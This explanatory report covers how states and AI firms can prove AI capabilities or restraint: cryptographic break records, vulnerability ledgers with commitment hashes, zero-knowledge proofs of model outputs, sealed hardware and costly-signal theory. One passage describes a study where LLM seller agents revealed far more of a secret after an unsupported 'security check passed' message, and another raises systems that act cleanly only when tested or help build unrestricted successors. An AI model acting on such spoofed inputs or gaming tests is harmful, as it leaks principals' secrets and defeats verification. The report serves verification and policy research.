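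The factors of RSA-260 prove that someone found them, but not how. Scientific American first reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, and Lu said, perhaps as a joke, that he had needed only pencil and paper. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo later credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs), which also run AI models. A 130-digit factor is the same however it was found, so a rival that sees only the factor can't tell whether the sender has a better AI model, a better algorithm or just more chips.

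Chips and good engineering seem to explain both records. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The run used about 30 GPU-years of computing over ten days, the equivalent of 1,100 chips working non-stop. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, estimates that the 2,048-bit numbers in common use are about 35 billion times harder to factor.

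Neither record revealed much. Nobody uses the challenge numbers to protect anything, so their factors are useless to a spy. Rivals did learn that factoring software runs well on GPUs, and Lu factored a third number, RSA-270, in November.

Cryptographers expect this kind of proof. When a researcher claimed in 2023 to have broken 2,048-bit RSA, *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA* (Munch-Andersen, 2023) argued in reply that anyone with a much better method would have included a solved challenge number. But a state that really could break 2,048-bit RSA would lose most of its advantage by proving it, because its rivals would change their encryption. It could instead factor RSA-280, the next number on the list, which takes only about 2.4 times as much work as RSA-896. That would prove only that it was slightly ahead of the public record, and rivals would probably conclude that it had bought more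 chips.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method of signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had cleared two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found with one researcher in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. CyberScoop reported that HAWK would need keys twice as large to give the same protection, which would remove much of its appeal.

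HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, so they did not have to judge it overnight.

Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why such an attack is easy to check. The attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher, but that subtle speed-up is much harder to confirm.

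Anthropic disclosed the whole method but lost little by doing so, because HAWK was not yet in use. A state that wanted to keep such a method secret could ask its rival to create a new key for the weakened version and send the public half, along with a message to sign. The state would return a forged signature, which the rival could quickly check. The rival would learn that HAWK has a weakness, and its mathematicians would start looking for it, but they would have to find it themselves.

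This doesn't work for every attack. In November 2026 Anthropic sent outside cryptographers an attack on mathematical problems related to the newest American encryption standards. Nobody can run it. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the standards this way. The experts had to study the mathematics instead, while the public waited. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes about ten days of rumours that made it seem as if encryption was collapsing.

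### A claim with no answer to check

Outsiders can't check the discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates and published no factor or forged signature.

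A rival can still judge the claim by how people act on it. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for an immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI companies*). Both companies also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, and the expense makes a bluff less likely.

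A rival can also learn something from the statement. To reassure the public, the companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new standards for resisting quantum computers. A rival's mathematicians can infer that they should study the older systems those standards replace, such as RSA.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Outsiders can also check a mathematical proof, although an expert may need weeks to read one. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

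The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proofs that a computer can check. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. A reader then only has to check that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. Cryptography Engineering warns that this can be difficult, because the value of such a proof depends heavily on how its author stated the theorem.

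The number of manuscripts makes it hard to believe that people wrote them. One talented engineer might factor a number, but no company has a team of mathematicians with unpublished results on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them, a rate that readers could not have calculated from the manuscripts alone.

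OpenAI gave away more than Lu or Weis did, because a proof includes the mathematical method. A rival can also train on the manuscripts, though a few hundred won't teach a model much. OpenAI kept the model itself, so the rival gets little help building one.

### The Mythos Preview release

When Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April 2026, anyone could check a few of the software flaws it presented, but outsiders had no way to check thousands of others. Anthropic didn't put the model on general sale. Roughly 50 organisations had access, and Anthropic promised them and later participants up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software. In June it invited about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company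 moved the partners into a larger programme that has three levels of access and that security professionals can apply to join.

Anthropic limited access to the model, but some of those who had it could credibly vouch for its capabilities. Google, one of the launch partners, sells competing models and would have had little reason to support an exaggerated claim. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it a step up from earlier ones, according to a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

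Everyone else had to rely on documents. Anthropic published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre said it could not test the model independently, but that the capabilities appeared to represent a significant change. A friendly government may accept documents that a rival would not.

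The technical report disclosed much of the technique. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of the model, each in an isolated environment with a program's source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then checked the bug reports. A rival could try the same procedure on its own model the day the technical report came out. It could also estimate the cost, because the report said that a thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost under $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

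Even the vague descriptions may have helped attackers. The report mentioned an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared server. It didn't name the product, but said it was written mainly in a memory-safe language and that the flaw was in one of the few operations without that protection. Few products fit this description, so an attacker had a short list of places to look.

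### How a commitment hash works

The digital fingerprints that Anthropic published for withheld flaws are commitment hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the current procedure:

1. Anthropic writes a document that describes the flaw. It gives the program, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it.
2. It puts the document through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into 128 characters. Changing one comma in the document would produce completely different characters.
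3. It publishes the 128 characters in a ledger and keeps the document secret.
4. It reports the flaw to the software's maintainers and publishes the document when the time allowed for repairs runs out. In April the company promised to do this within 135 days of the report.
5. Readers put the document through the same formula. If they get the same 128 characters, Anthropic has not changed the document since it published the hash.

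This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to find two documents with the same hash. But a short document is easy to guess. If a state commits to a test score between 0 and 100, its rival can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the state should add a long random string to the document before hashing it, and reveal the string along with the score.

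An unopened hash proves almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind theirs could be empty. A dishonest sender could also commit to a thousand guesses and later open only the correct ones. Anthropic's rules partly prevent this. It never removes a hash from the ledger and marks any it withdraws, so a rival can count the withdrawn and unopened entries.

The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. A careful rival would regularly save its own copies of the ledger and trust only the dates when it saved them.

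### The ledger and the problem of false alarms

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, 2026, on its dashboard. "Disclosed" means the company has told the maintainers, and most of the details are still secret.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |
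| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Few of these figures were available in April, when Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had shown only a "highlight reel". They pointed out that the company had not said how often the model raised false alarms. It had said that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that doesn't measure false alarms. If a model reports thousands of imaginary flaws, skilled people still have to find the real ones.

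The later figures resolve much of this objection. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so about one in 17 was a false alarm. But the firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious, so the rest may include a higher share of false alarms. If all the unreviewed ones were false, only 16% of the total would be real. Anthropic also reported 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed flaws without outside review. In November it lowered some of its totals, mainly because many reported flaws were duplicates.

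A sceptical rival should give the most weight to the 629 patches. Anthropic pays the firms that confirm its findings, but overworked maintainers have no reason to fix flaws that don't exist.

Schneier and Lie also doubted that the model would do as well on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and older embedded devices. The ledger can't settle this, because it covers open-source projects. It is good evidence that Claude can find flaws in a web server, but weaker evidence that it can find them in the controllers of a rival's power station.

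### Auditing a ledger by random sample

A rival doesn't need to see every document to test a ledger. Suppose it picks 60 entries at random, the sender opens them and all 60 describe real flaws. If only 95% of the entries in the ledger were valid, the chance of this would be

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

and it would be smaller still if fewer were valid. The rival can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of the entries are valid. The same sample is enough for a ledger of 7,000 entries or 70,000. To reach the same confidence that 99% are valid, the rival would need 299 entries without a single failure.

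The test is so strict that the ledger would pass only about 3% of the time if 94.2% of Anthropic's entries were valid, the share outside firms found in their reviews. If three of 60 entries failed, the rival could be 95% confident only that at least 87% of the entries were valid, though that might be enough to take the threat seriously.

In Anton and Yao's model, a seller with little to forfeit has to give away most of her knowledge to prove that she has the rest. With hashes, the sender can reveal much less, because it has committed to every entry in advance and doesn't choose which ones to open. Opening 60 entries reveals less than 1% of Anthropic's ledger. The method is less attractive for small stocks, since a state with 80 flaws would have to open 36 of them to pass the same test.

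The two sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a valid entry, or the sender could fill its ledger with trivial bugs. If the ledger shows only hashes, the sender can safely let the rival choose which entries to open, because the rival can't target the most valuable flaws. But opening an entry before maintainers fix the flaw would endanger the software's users. A responsible sender would wait for the patches, so the audit could take months.

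### Rules for a staged demonstration

If the sender chooses the task, it may have bought the answer or worked on it for a year beforehand. The rival should therefore have a say in the task. But if it had a free choice, it could ask for something it wants, such as a break in a third country's cipher, or set harder and harder tasks to find the limits of the capability. The two sides can avoid these problems by agreeing on the type and number of tasks, then drawing them at random. New keys for a weakened cipher are a good choice because the supply is unlimited and the answers are worthless afterwards. The sender should deliver all its answers at the deadline so that the rival can't work out how long each one took.

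Nobody needs to watch the demonstration if the rival only wants to know whether the sender can solve the problem. A witness is needed when the sender claims that an AI system solved it alone, since a correct answer doesn't rule out human help. The rival's own experts would be the most convincing witnesses, but they would see the prompts and tools. A neutral observer could watch the sender's staff and network connections and report only whether anyone had intervened. The sender must not be able to stop the observer from publishing an unfavourable report.

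The sender should also fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many failed. A system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so a film of a single success is poor evidence of reliability. CIRG also wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. That is good advice for a company that wants to help defenders, but a state trying to deter a rival would be showing the rival which defences work. The state should instead report the number of failures and the total effort without naming the targets that resisted.

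If the rival won't help plan the demonstration, the sender can write a plan that sets the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and publish a hash of it before starting. It can then publish the plan with the results, so that anyone can see whether the sender left out a bad run.

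## Proving a statement about a model without showing the model

A commitment hash proves nothing until the sender discloses the document behind it, and each disclosure reveals some information to the rival. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and researchers later adapted it to verify nuclear warheads.

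### Marbles and warheads

Suppose Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him the number. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets and lets Bob decide which cup to empty into which bucket. Bob then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. Alice would have chosen the number in the buckets to bring the total to 100 whatever the cups held, so Bob learns only that the cups match.

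If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets of 70 and 60 so that both totals came to 100. But half the time Bob would choose the other pairing and count 90 and 110. If she had to repeat the trick five times with new buckets, her chance of going undetected would be 1 in 32.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston used this example in *Nature* in 2014 to introduce a way of inspecting warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but ordinary measurements would reveal its design. The inspector therefore compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

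1. The host secretly preloads two sets of neutron detectors with the "negative" of the template, so that a detector that will receive few neutrons starts with a high count.
2. The inspector decides which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object.
3. The two sides send neutrons through both, and the new counts add to the preloaded ones.
4. If the object matches the template, every detector ends at the same agreed total, apart from random noise.

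Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and the template lets 300 neutrons through at one spot and 600 at another, so the host preloads 700 and 400. Noise on a count of 1,000 is about 32, so a fake that let 450 neutrons through at the first spot would stand out with a total of 1,150. The host must also preload realistic noise, because otherwise the amount of noise at each spot would reveal how many neutrons had come through the warhead.

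Glaser and Goldston tested the method with Sébastien Philippe and Francesco d'Errico, and reported the results in *Nature Communications* in 2016. They used arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles and needed no electronics that either side could tamper with. The system could tell different arrangements apart.

The protocol protects the host only if the host is honest, because an object that doesn't match the template leaves a partial image of the difference between them. The protocol also proves only that the object matches the template, so the inspector needs some other reason to believe that the template is real.

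### Proving a test score

A developer could prove a model's score in a similar way:

1. It publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. The rival supplies the test questions, which the developer can no longer train that model on.
3. The developer runs the test and publishes the score, with a proof that the committed weights earned it.
4. The rival checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The rival can check the calculation without repeating it. The developer's software writes every step as an equation and commits to all the intermediate numbers. The checking software then tests random combinations of the equations. One false step would almost certainly make a random combination fail, so a short check can cover billions of steps. Random masking keeps the numbers the rival sees from revealing the weights.

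South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proved statements about several kinds of small model without showing the models. Their language model had about 250,000 parameters, and each proof took about 46 minutes. A language model needs a separate proof for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Checking a proof took under three seconds, but the developer needed a 219-gigabyte file to make proofs.

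The simplest way to publish a result is to bundle the individual proofs together, but this shows the rival every answer as well as the score, and the rival can train on those answers. An additional proof can combine the results to reveal the score without the answers, though this takes more computation. Even then, the rival learns the general type of model.

Such proofs take far less computation now than they did then. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove that an answer came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The largest model for which anyone appears to have proved an answer by late 2026 is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic did this with FlashProve, which it announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The company suggests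 such proofs could help verify compliance with agreements to pace AI development.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve hides the weights and handles about 111 tokens a second on one high-end chip. By default, each proof covers a passage of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, which suits multiple-choice tests. At this speed, 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one chip.

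Solberg's own system covers whole replies and can handle up to 16,384 tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. Proving tokens takes it 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. However, it doesn't hide the weights well enough for a secret model.

These limits rule out many of the tests a rival would care about most. An AI agent that attacks a network can produce far more text than they allow, and the proof would also have to cover the behaviour of any outside programs the agent uses. South and colleagues encountered this second difficulty even with a simple programming test, because proving the score privately meant proving that the model's code had run correctly.

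Both new systems also prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic can vary between machines. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof is about a stand-in, not the model that customers use. This is a serious problem for customers, but less so for a rival judging a state's strength, because a state whose stand-in passes a difficult test has a model that can pass it.

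### Sealed hardware and the NDAI proposal

A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. It also issues a certificate showing which program ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, treats the certificate as evidence that a given input and program produced the output. The sender could load its weights and the rival could load its questions, and only the score would come out. This needs no lengthy proof, so the test can be much longer.

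Stephenson and colleagues propose a system called NDAI that uses this hardware to escape the disclosure paradox. An AI agent for the seller and one for the buyer run inside the sealed machine. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole idea, and the two bargain. If they agree, the machine releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything.

In the hold-up example, the seller showed nothing and earned only 0.4, half of the 0.8 her idea was worth. With the sealed machine, the agents split the gain from a deal equally, so she shows everything and receives 0.6, while the buyer gains 0.2.

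If someone can break into the hardware, the result changes to partial disclosure. Stephenson and colleagues assume that several companies each hold part of the key, and that k of them would have to conspire to steal the secret. They would share its value, ω, if they succeeded, but each would pay a penalty C if caught. If the probability of catching them is q, the secret is safe as long as

(1 − q) × ω/k ≤ q × C

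The seller should put no more into the machine than this limit allows. If the limit in the example is 0.3, she shows 0.3 of her 0.8, withholds the rest, and earns 0.475. That is more than the 0.4 she would earn by showing nothing, but less than the 0.6 she would earn with perfect security.

A rough estimate for commercial hardware assumes three conspirators, a 4.4% chance of catching them and a penalty of $7.5 billion each, mostly in lost business. The most valuable secret such hardware could protect would then be worth about $1 billion.

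The limit is probably much lower for states. An intelligence service could compensate a company for its lost business, or order it to cooperate and keep quiet. A state's most important AI capabilities may also be worth far more than $1 billion. The useful part of the result is its advice to put into the machine only what the sender could accept losing.

The rival also has to trust the hardware. Song points out that a certificate moves trust to the chip maker's secret keys and software. Chinese and American inspectors would each have little reason to trust a certificate from the other country's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a data centre instead, but this is more useful for monitoring an agreed limit than for proving a capability.

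Whoever has the machine can also attack it physically. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract certificate-signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems. Someone with those keys can forge a certificate for a machine that isn't sealed.

### Whether AI agents can tell that they are safe

NDAI works only if the seller's agent shares the secret when the machine is secure and keeps it when the machine isn't. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this, using ten models and ten inventions. Each model played a seller's agent replying to a buyer in four situations. They ran each combination of model, invention and situation five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the invention each reply gave away.

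| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a sealed machine | 0.303 |
| It was in a sealed machine | 0.445 |
| It was in a sealed machine, and a security check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in a sealed machine, but a security check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they were only told that the machine was sealed. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531.

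The experiment used no real sealed machine, and the check only returned "true" or "false". Anyone who controls an agent's inputs can type "true", so ignoring a pass wasn't necessarily a mistake. It is more worrying that an unsupported claim raised disclosure by nearly half. A state that used such an agent should have its own engineers verify the certificate before they give the agent any secrets.

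### Disclosure that depends on the other side

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study a different solution, in which each player can commit to reveal its private information only if the other makes a suitable commitment in return. They prove that, under certain conditions, such players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. They also show how computer programs that can inspect each other could make these commitments.

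In the bargaining example, a strong state, A, preferred to fight for 0.65 rather than prove its strength and get 0.62. Suppose B first binds itself to give A 0.70 if the proof succeeds. A can then safely reveal its strength, because B can no longer use what it learns to get a better deal. A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.30, and both do better than they would in a war.

Two programs can make such promises if each can read the other's code. A government can't let a rival read its future decisions, and sealed hardware can't force a government to withdraw troops or hand over territory. The idea is easier for two states to use when both have information to exchange. A machine could hold test results from both countries and release them only when both sets were complete. Neither country could look at the other's results and refuse to show its own, though either could still submit results from a weaker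 model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The tested model may not be the one in use. The developer can partly address this by producing later proofs from the same committed weights, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from an AI verification meeting, describes it as technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge answers at random. If a switch to another model affected 5% of the answers, 60 random challenges would probably expose it. But this covers only answers that the rival can see, and proofs about one model can't reveal a second model in a military data centre.

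Song's system saves money by checking a random sample of the computation inside each answer. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass. A stricter setting that limits the skipped share to 10% costs more because it takes 2,073 samples instead of 315.

A proof also can't fix a bad test. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel and assumes it is a forklift, when it is actually an elephant. An expert who could examine the model freely would notice this kind of mistake, but a rival that only receives proofs has to know in advance what to ask.

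The same problem affects CAISI's secret PortBench test. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of a private test and proving models' scores on that test. CAISI could in principle do this with DeepSeek's public weights, so that DeepSeek could confirm its score without seeing the questions. DeepSeek still wouldn't know whether the questions were fair, so CAISI could let it inspect a random tenth of them and then retire those.

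Some answers can't be checked by calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that need an outside judgement or measurement, such as a laboratory test of a new drug. A proof can show that a model designed a certain molecule, but someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

### How much repeated proofs leak

A single result can't leak more information than it contains. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. A score on a 1,000-question test, with one point per question, carries at most ten bits, but a list of which questions the model got right can carry 1,000. The weights of a large model contain trillions of bits, so a rival can't rebuild the model from scores, though it could learn a good deal about the model's weaknesses from a detailed list.

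The proofs themselves can leak much more if they aren't fully zero-knowledge. Each of Solberg's proofs exposes a small random part of an encoded copy of the weights. A rival would have about 4% of that copy after 1,000 proofs and half of it after about 19,000, which is enough to calculate every weight. A developer that attached such a proof to every answer would quickly give away its model. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can safely be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

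A missing proof can also reveal information. The whole-number version of a model sometimes gives a different output from the version customers use, and an honest developer then cannot give a valid proof. Song shows that these failures depend on the model's hidden internal values, so a rival that asks enough questions can learn something from the pattern of refusals. A developer can avoid this by running the test on the whole-number version.

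### Comparison with a guarded room

The older alternative is to invite the rival's experts to test the model in a guarded room, on a computer with no outside connection. They bring their own questions, the host's guards watch them, and they leave with only the agreed result.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware | Guarded room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival has to trust | The mathematics and the checking software | The chip maker and whoever has the machine | Its experts' inspection of the room and computer |
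| Length of test | Thousands of tokens at most | Hours or days | Hours or days |
| Can the rival change its questions during the test? | Only with new proofs | Yes, through an agent | Yes |
| Worst leak | Weights, if the proof hides them badly | Everything in the machine | Whatever the experts remember or smuggle out |

The room is the only one of these methods that already suits a long, realistic test between states that distrust each other's chips. The main difficulty is that whoever supplies the computer might have hidden a radio in it. One solution is to buy several identical machines, pick one at random for the test and let each side take apart some of the others. The experts will also remember what they see, so the host should show them scores rather than full answers where it can, and choose in advance which kinds of question they may ask.

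*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an undated forum post on checking a rival's AI computing, similarly makes isolated computers its tentative first choice and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an option for when they mature. Inspectors can check a sample of earlier work by rerunning it on these computers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that inspectors can reproduce the output of modern AI software exactly if they know the hardware, software, weights and a few other settings, so any difference means that the rival's declaration was wrong.

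The methods also work well together. The experts could watch the computer hash the weights before the test and take the hash home. To show later that it was still using the same model, the host could answer a few short questions with zero-knowledge proofs, without inviting the experts back.

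## Showing restraint

A state that wants to show restraint has to convince its rival that it has no dangerous system anywhere, that it doesn't want to use its power to attack, and that it won't change its mind once it is stronger. Tests and proofs help very little with this. A low score may only mean the developer held its model back, and a zero-knowledge proof covers only the model the developer submits.

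In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage gives two reasons why it is especially hard to prove that an AI system is harmless. The same system can do both harmless and harmful work, and the information that would prove it harmless may expose trade secrets or weaken security. He points out that even cars are hard to verify. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

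A rival can't inspect a state's intentions directly, but it can judge them by what the state is willing to give up. Political scientists have studied which sacrifices are convincing.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act that a state would be unwilling to take if its claim about itself were false. In 1997 Fearon described two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

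- Tying hands costs nothing unless the sender breaks its word. A government that publicly promises to test every advanced model before using it will pay in embarrassment if someone catches it skipping the tests.
- Sunk costs are payments the sender makes now and never recovers, such as the price of building a national centre for testing AI.
- Installment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does in the meantime. A government might commit itself to years of accounting for the chips in its data centres.
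- Reducible costs are payments the sender makes now and can recover by keeping its word. A state could place AI chips under another country's control and lose them if it attacked anyone.

The first three examples follow suggestions from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For reducible costs, CSET suggests investing in AI models whose workings people can understand. Such investment is weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state would also benefit from understanding its models.

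Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation was a reducible cost because it would have made a war less costly for him, and it made his threat to fight more believable. A state that wants to show restraint instead needs a cost that it recovers by not fighting.

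### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The text described one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives the average ratings.

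| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cheap signal was no more convincing than a free one, except when X could get its money back by following through. Expensive signals were more convincing, although the evidence for installment costs is weak because the difference between 4.00 and 4.35 could easily be chance.

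The advantage of reducible costs may be partly due to the wording. All four versions with a cost of 0 describe the same costless threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Reducible costs started lowest, so they had the most room to rise. At a cost of 10, they were about as convincing as tying hands.

Governments might also read signals differently from the public. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon partly address this worry in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, where they found that both of Fearon's signals also influenced members of the Israeli parliament. A bigger limitation is that Quek tested threats, and some signals that make a threat believable don't make a promise of restraint more believable.

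### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use advanced AI to threaten the rival's survival. They start with the hardest case, in which the rival is sure that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way everywhere indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that expects one may attack before it arrives.

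They identify two problems for any signal of restraint. The power shift problem is that good behaviour by a country that others can still punish is poor evidence of how it would behave once no one could punish it. Money also becomes less convincing as a signal, because a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Voters may replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

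The power shift problem comes down to one inequality. Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage against the rival, and m what it would lose by breaking its promise. It gets 0 if it keeps the promise and V − m if it breaks it, so it keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V

Suppose an aggressive government gains V = 100 by breaking the promise and loses m = 5 in reputation. It still comes out 95 ahead. The loss could be that small because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. If m were 100 or more, both restrained and aggressive governments would make the promise and keep it. The rival would never learn which kind it was facing, but it could rely on the promise either way.

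Sunk costs can't show restraint. Suppose the rival will attack unless the United States pays for some expensive gesture, and that war would leave the United States 20 worse off. A restrained government will pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will pay up to 120, because it also gets a chance to dominate, which it values at 100. An aggressive government will therefore pay for any gesture that a restrained one would, so the gesture can't distinguish between them. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A national testing centre may be useful, but paying for one doesn't show restraint.

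The type shift problem is that a restrained government may later turn aggressive. Suppose this happens with probability p, and the rival would lose c by fighting a preventive war and B by being crushed later. The rival holds back only if p ≤ c/B. If c is 20 and B is 100, it will tolerate a risk of up to 20%. If it could stop the American programme with a smaller loss, for example 5 from sabotaging data centres, it would tolerate only 5%.

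Laws could give a government more to lose by breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI weapons might meet neither condition. Such laws can also reveal secrets. If Congress suddenly tightened its oversight of secret weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that some were coming.

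### Removing the option to attack

A more reliable approach is to make an attack impossible, or at least very hard. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities an attack would need, or that refuse to help anyone carry one out.

Developers can't yet make models reliably refuse military work, and the rival would also have to believe that no unrestricted systems existed. Even a model that refused all military work might invent a material or an engine that ordinary engineers could turn into a weapon. The model might also help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Requiring each model to pass its restrictions on to the next would address this, but it could make a bad restriction permanent.

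Weapons could carry restrictions too. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace only has to track its location. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to determine whether an attack is under way, and both its owner and its enemy would have reasons to fool it. Either kind reassures the rival only if the United States has few unrestricted weapons.

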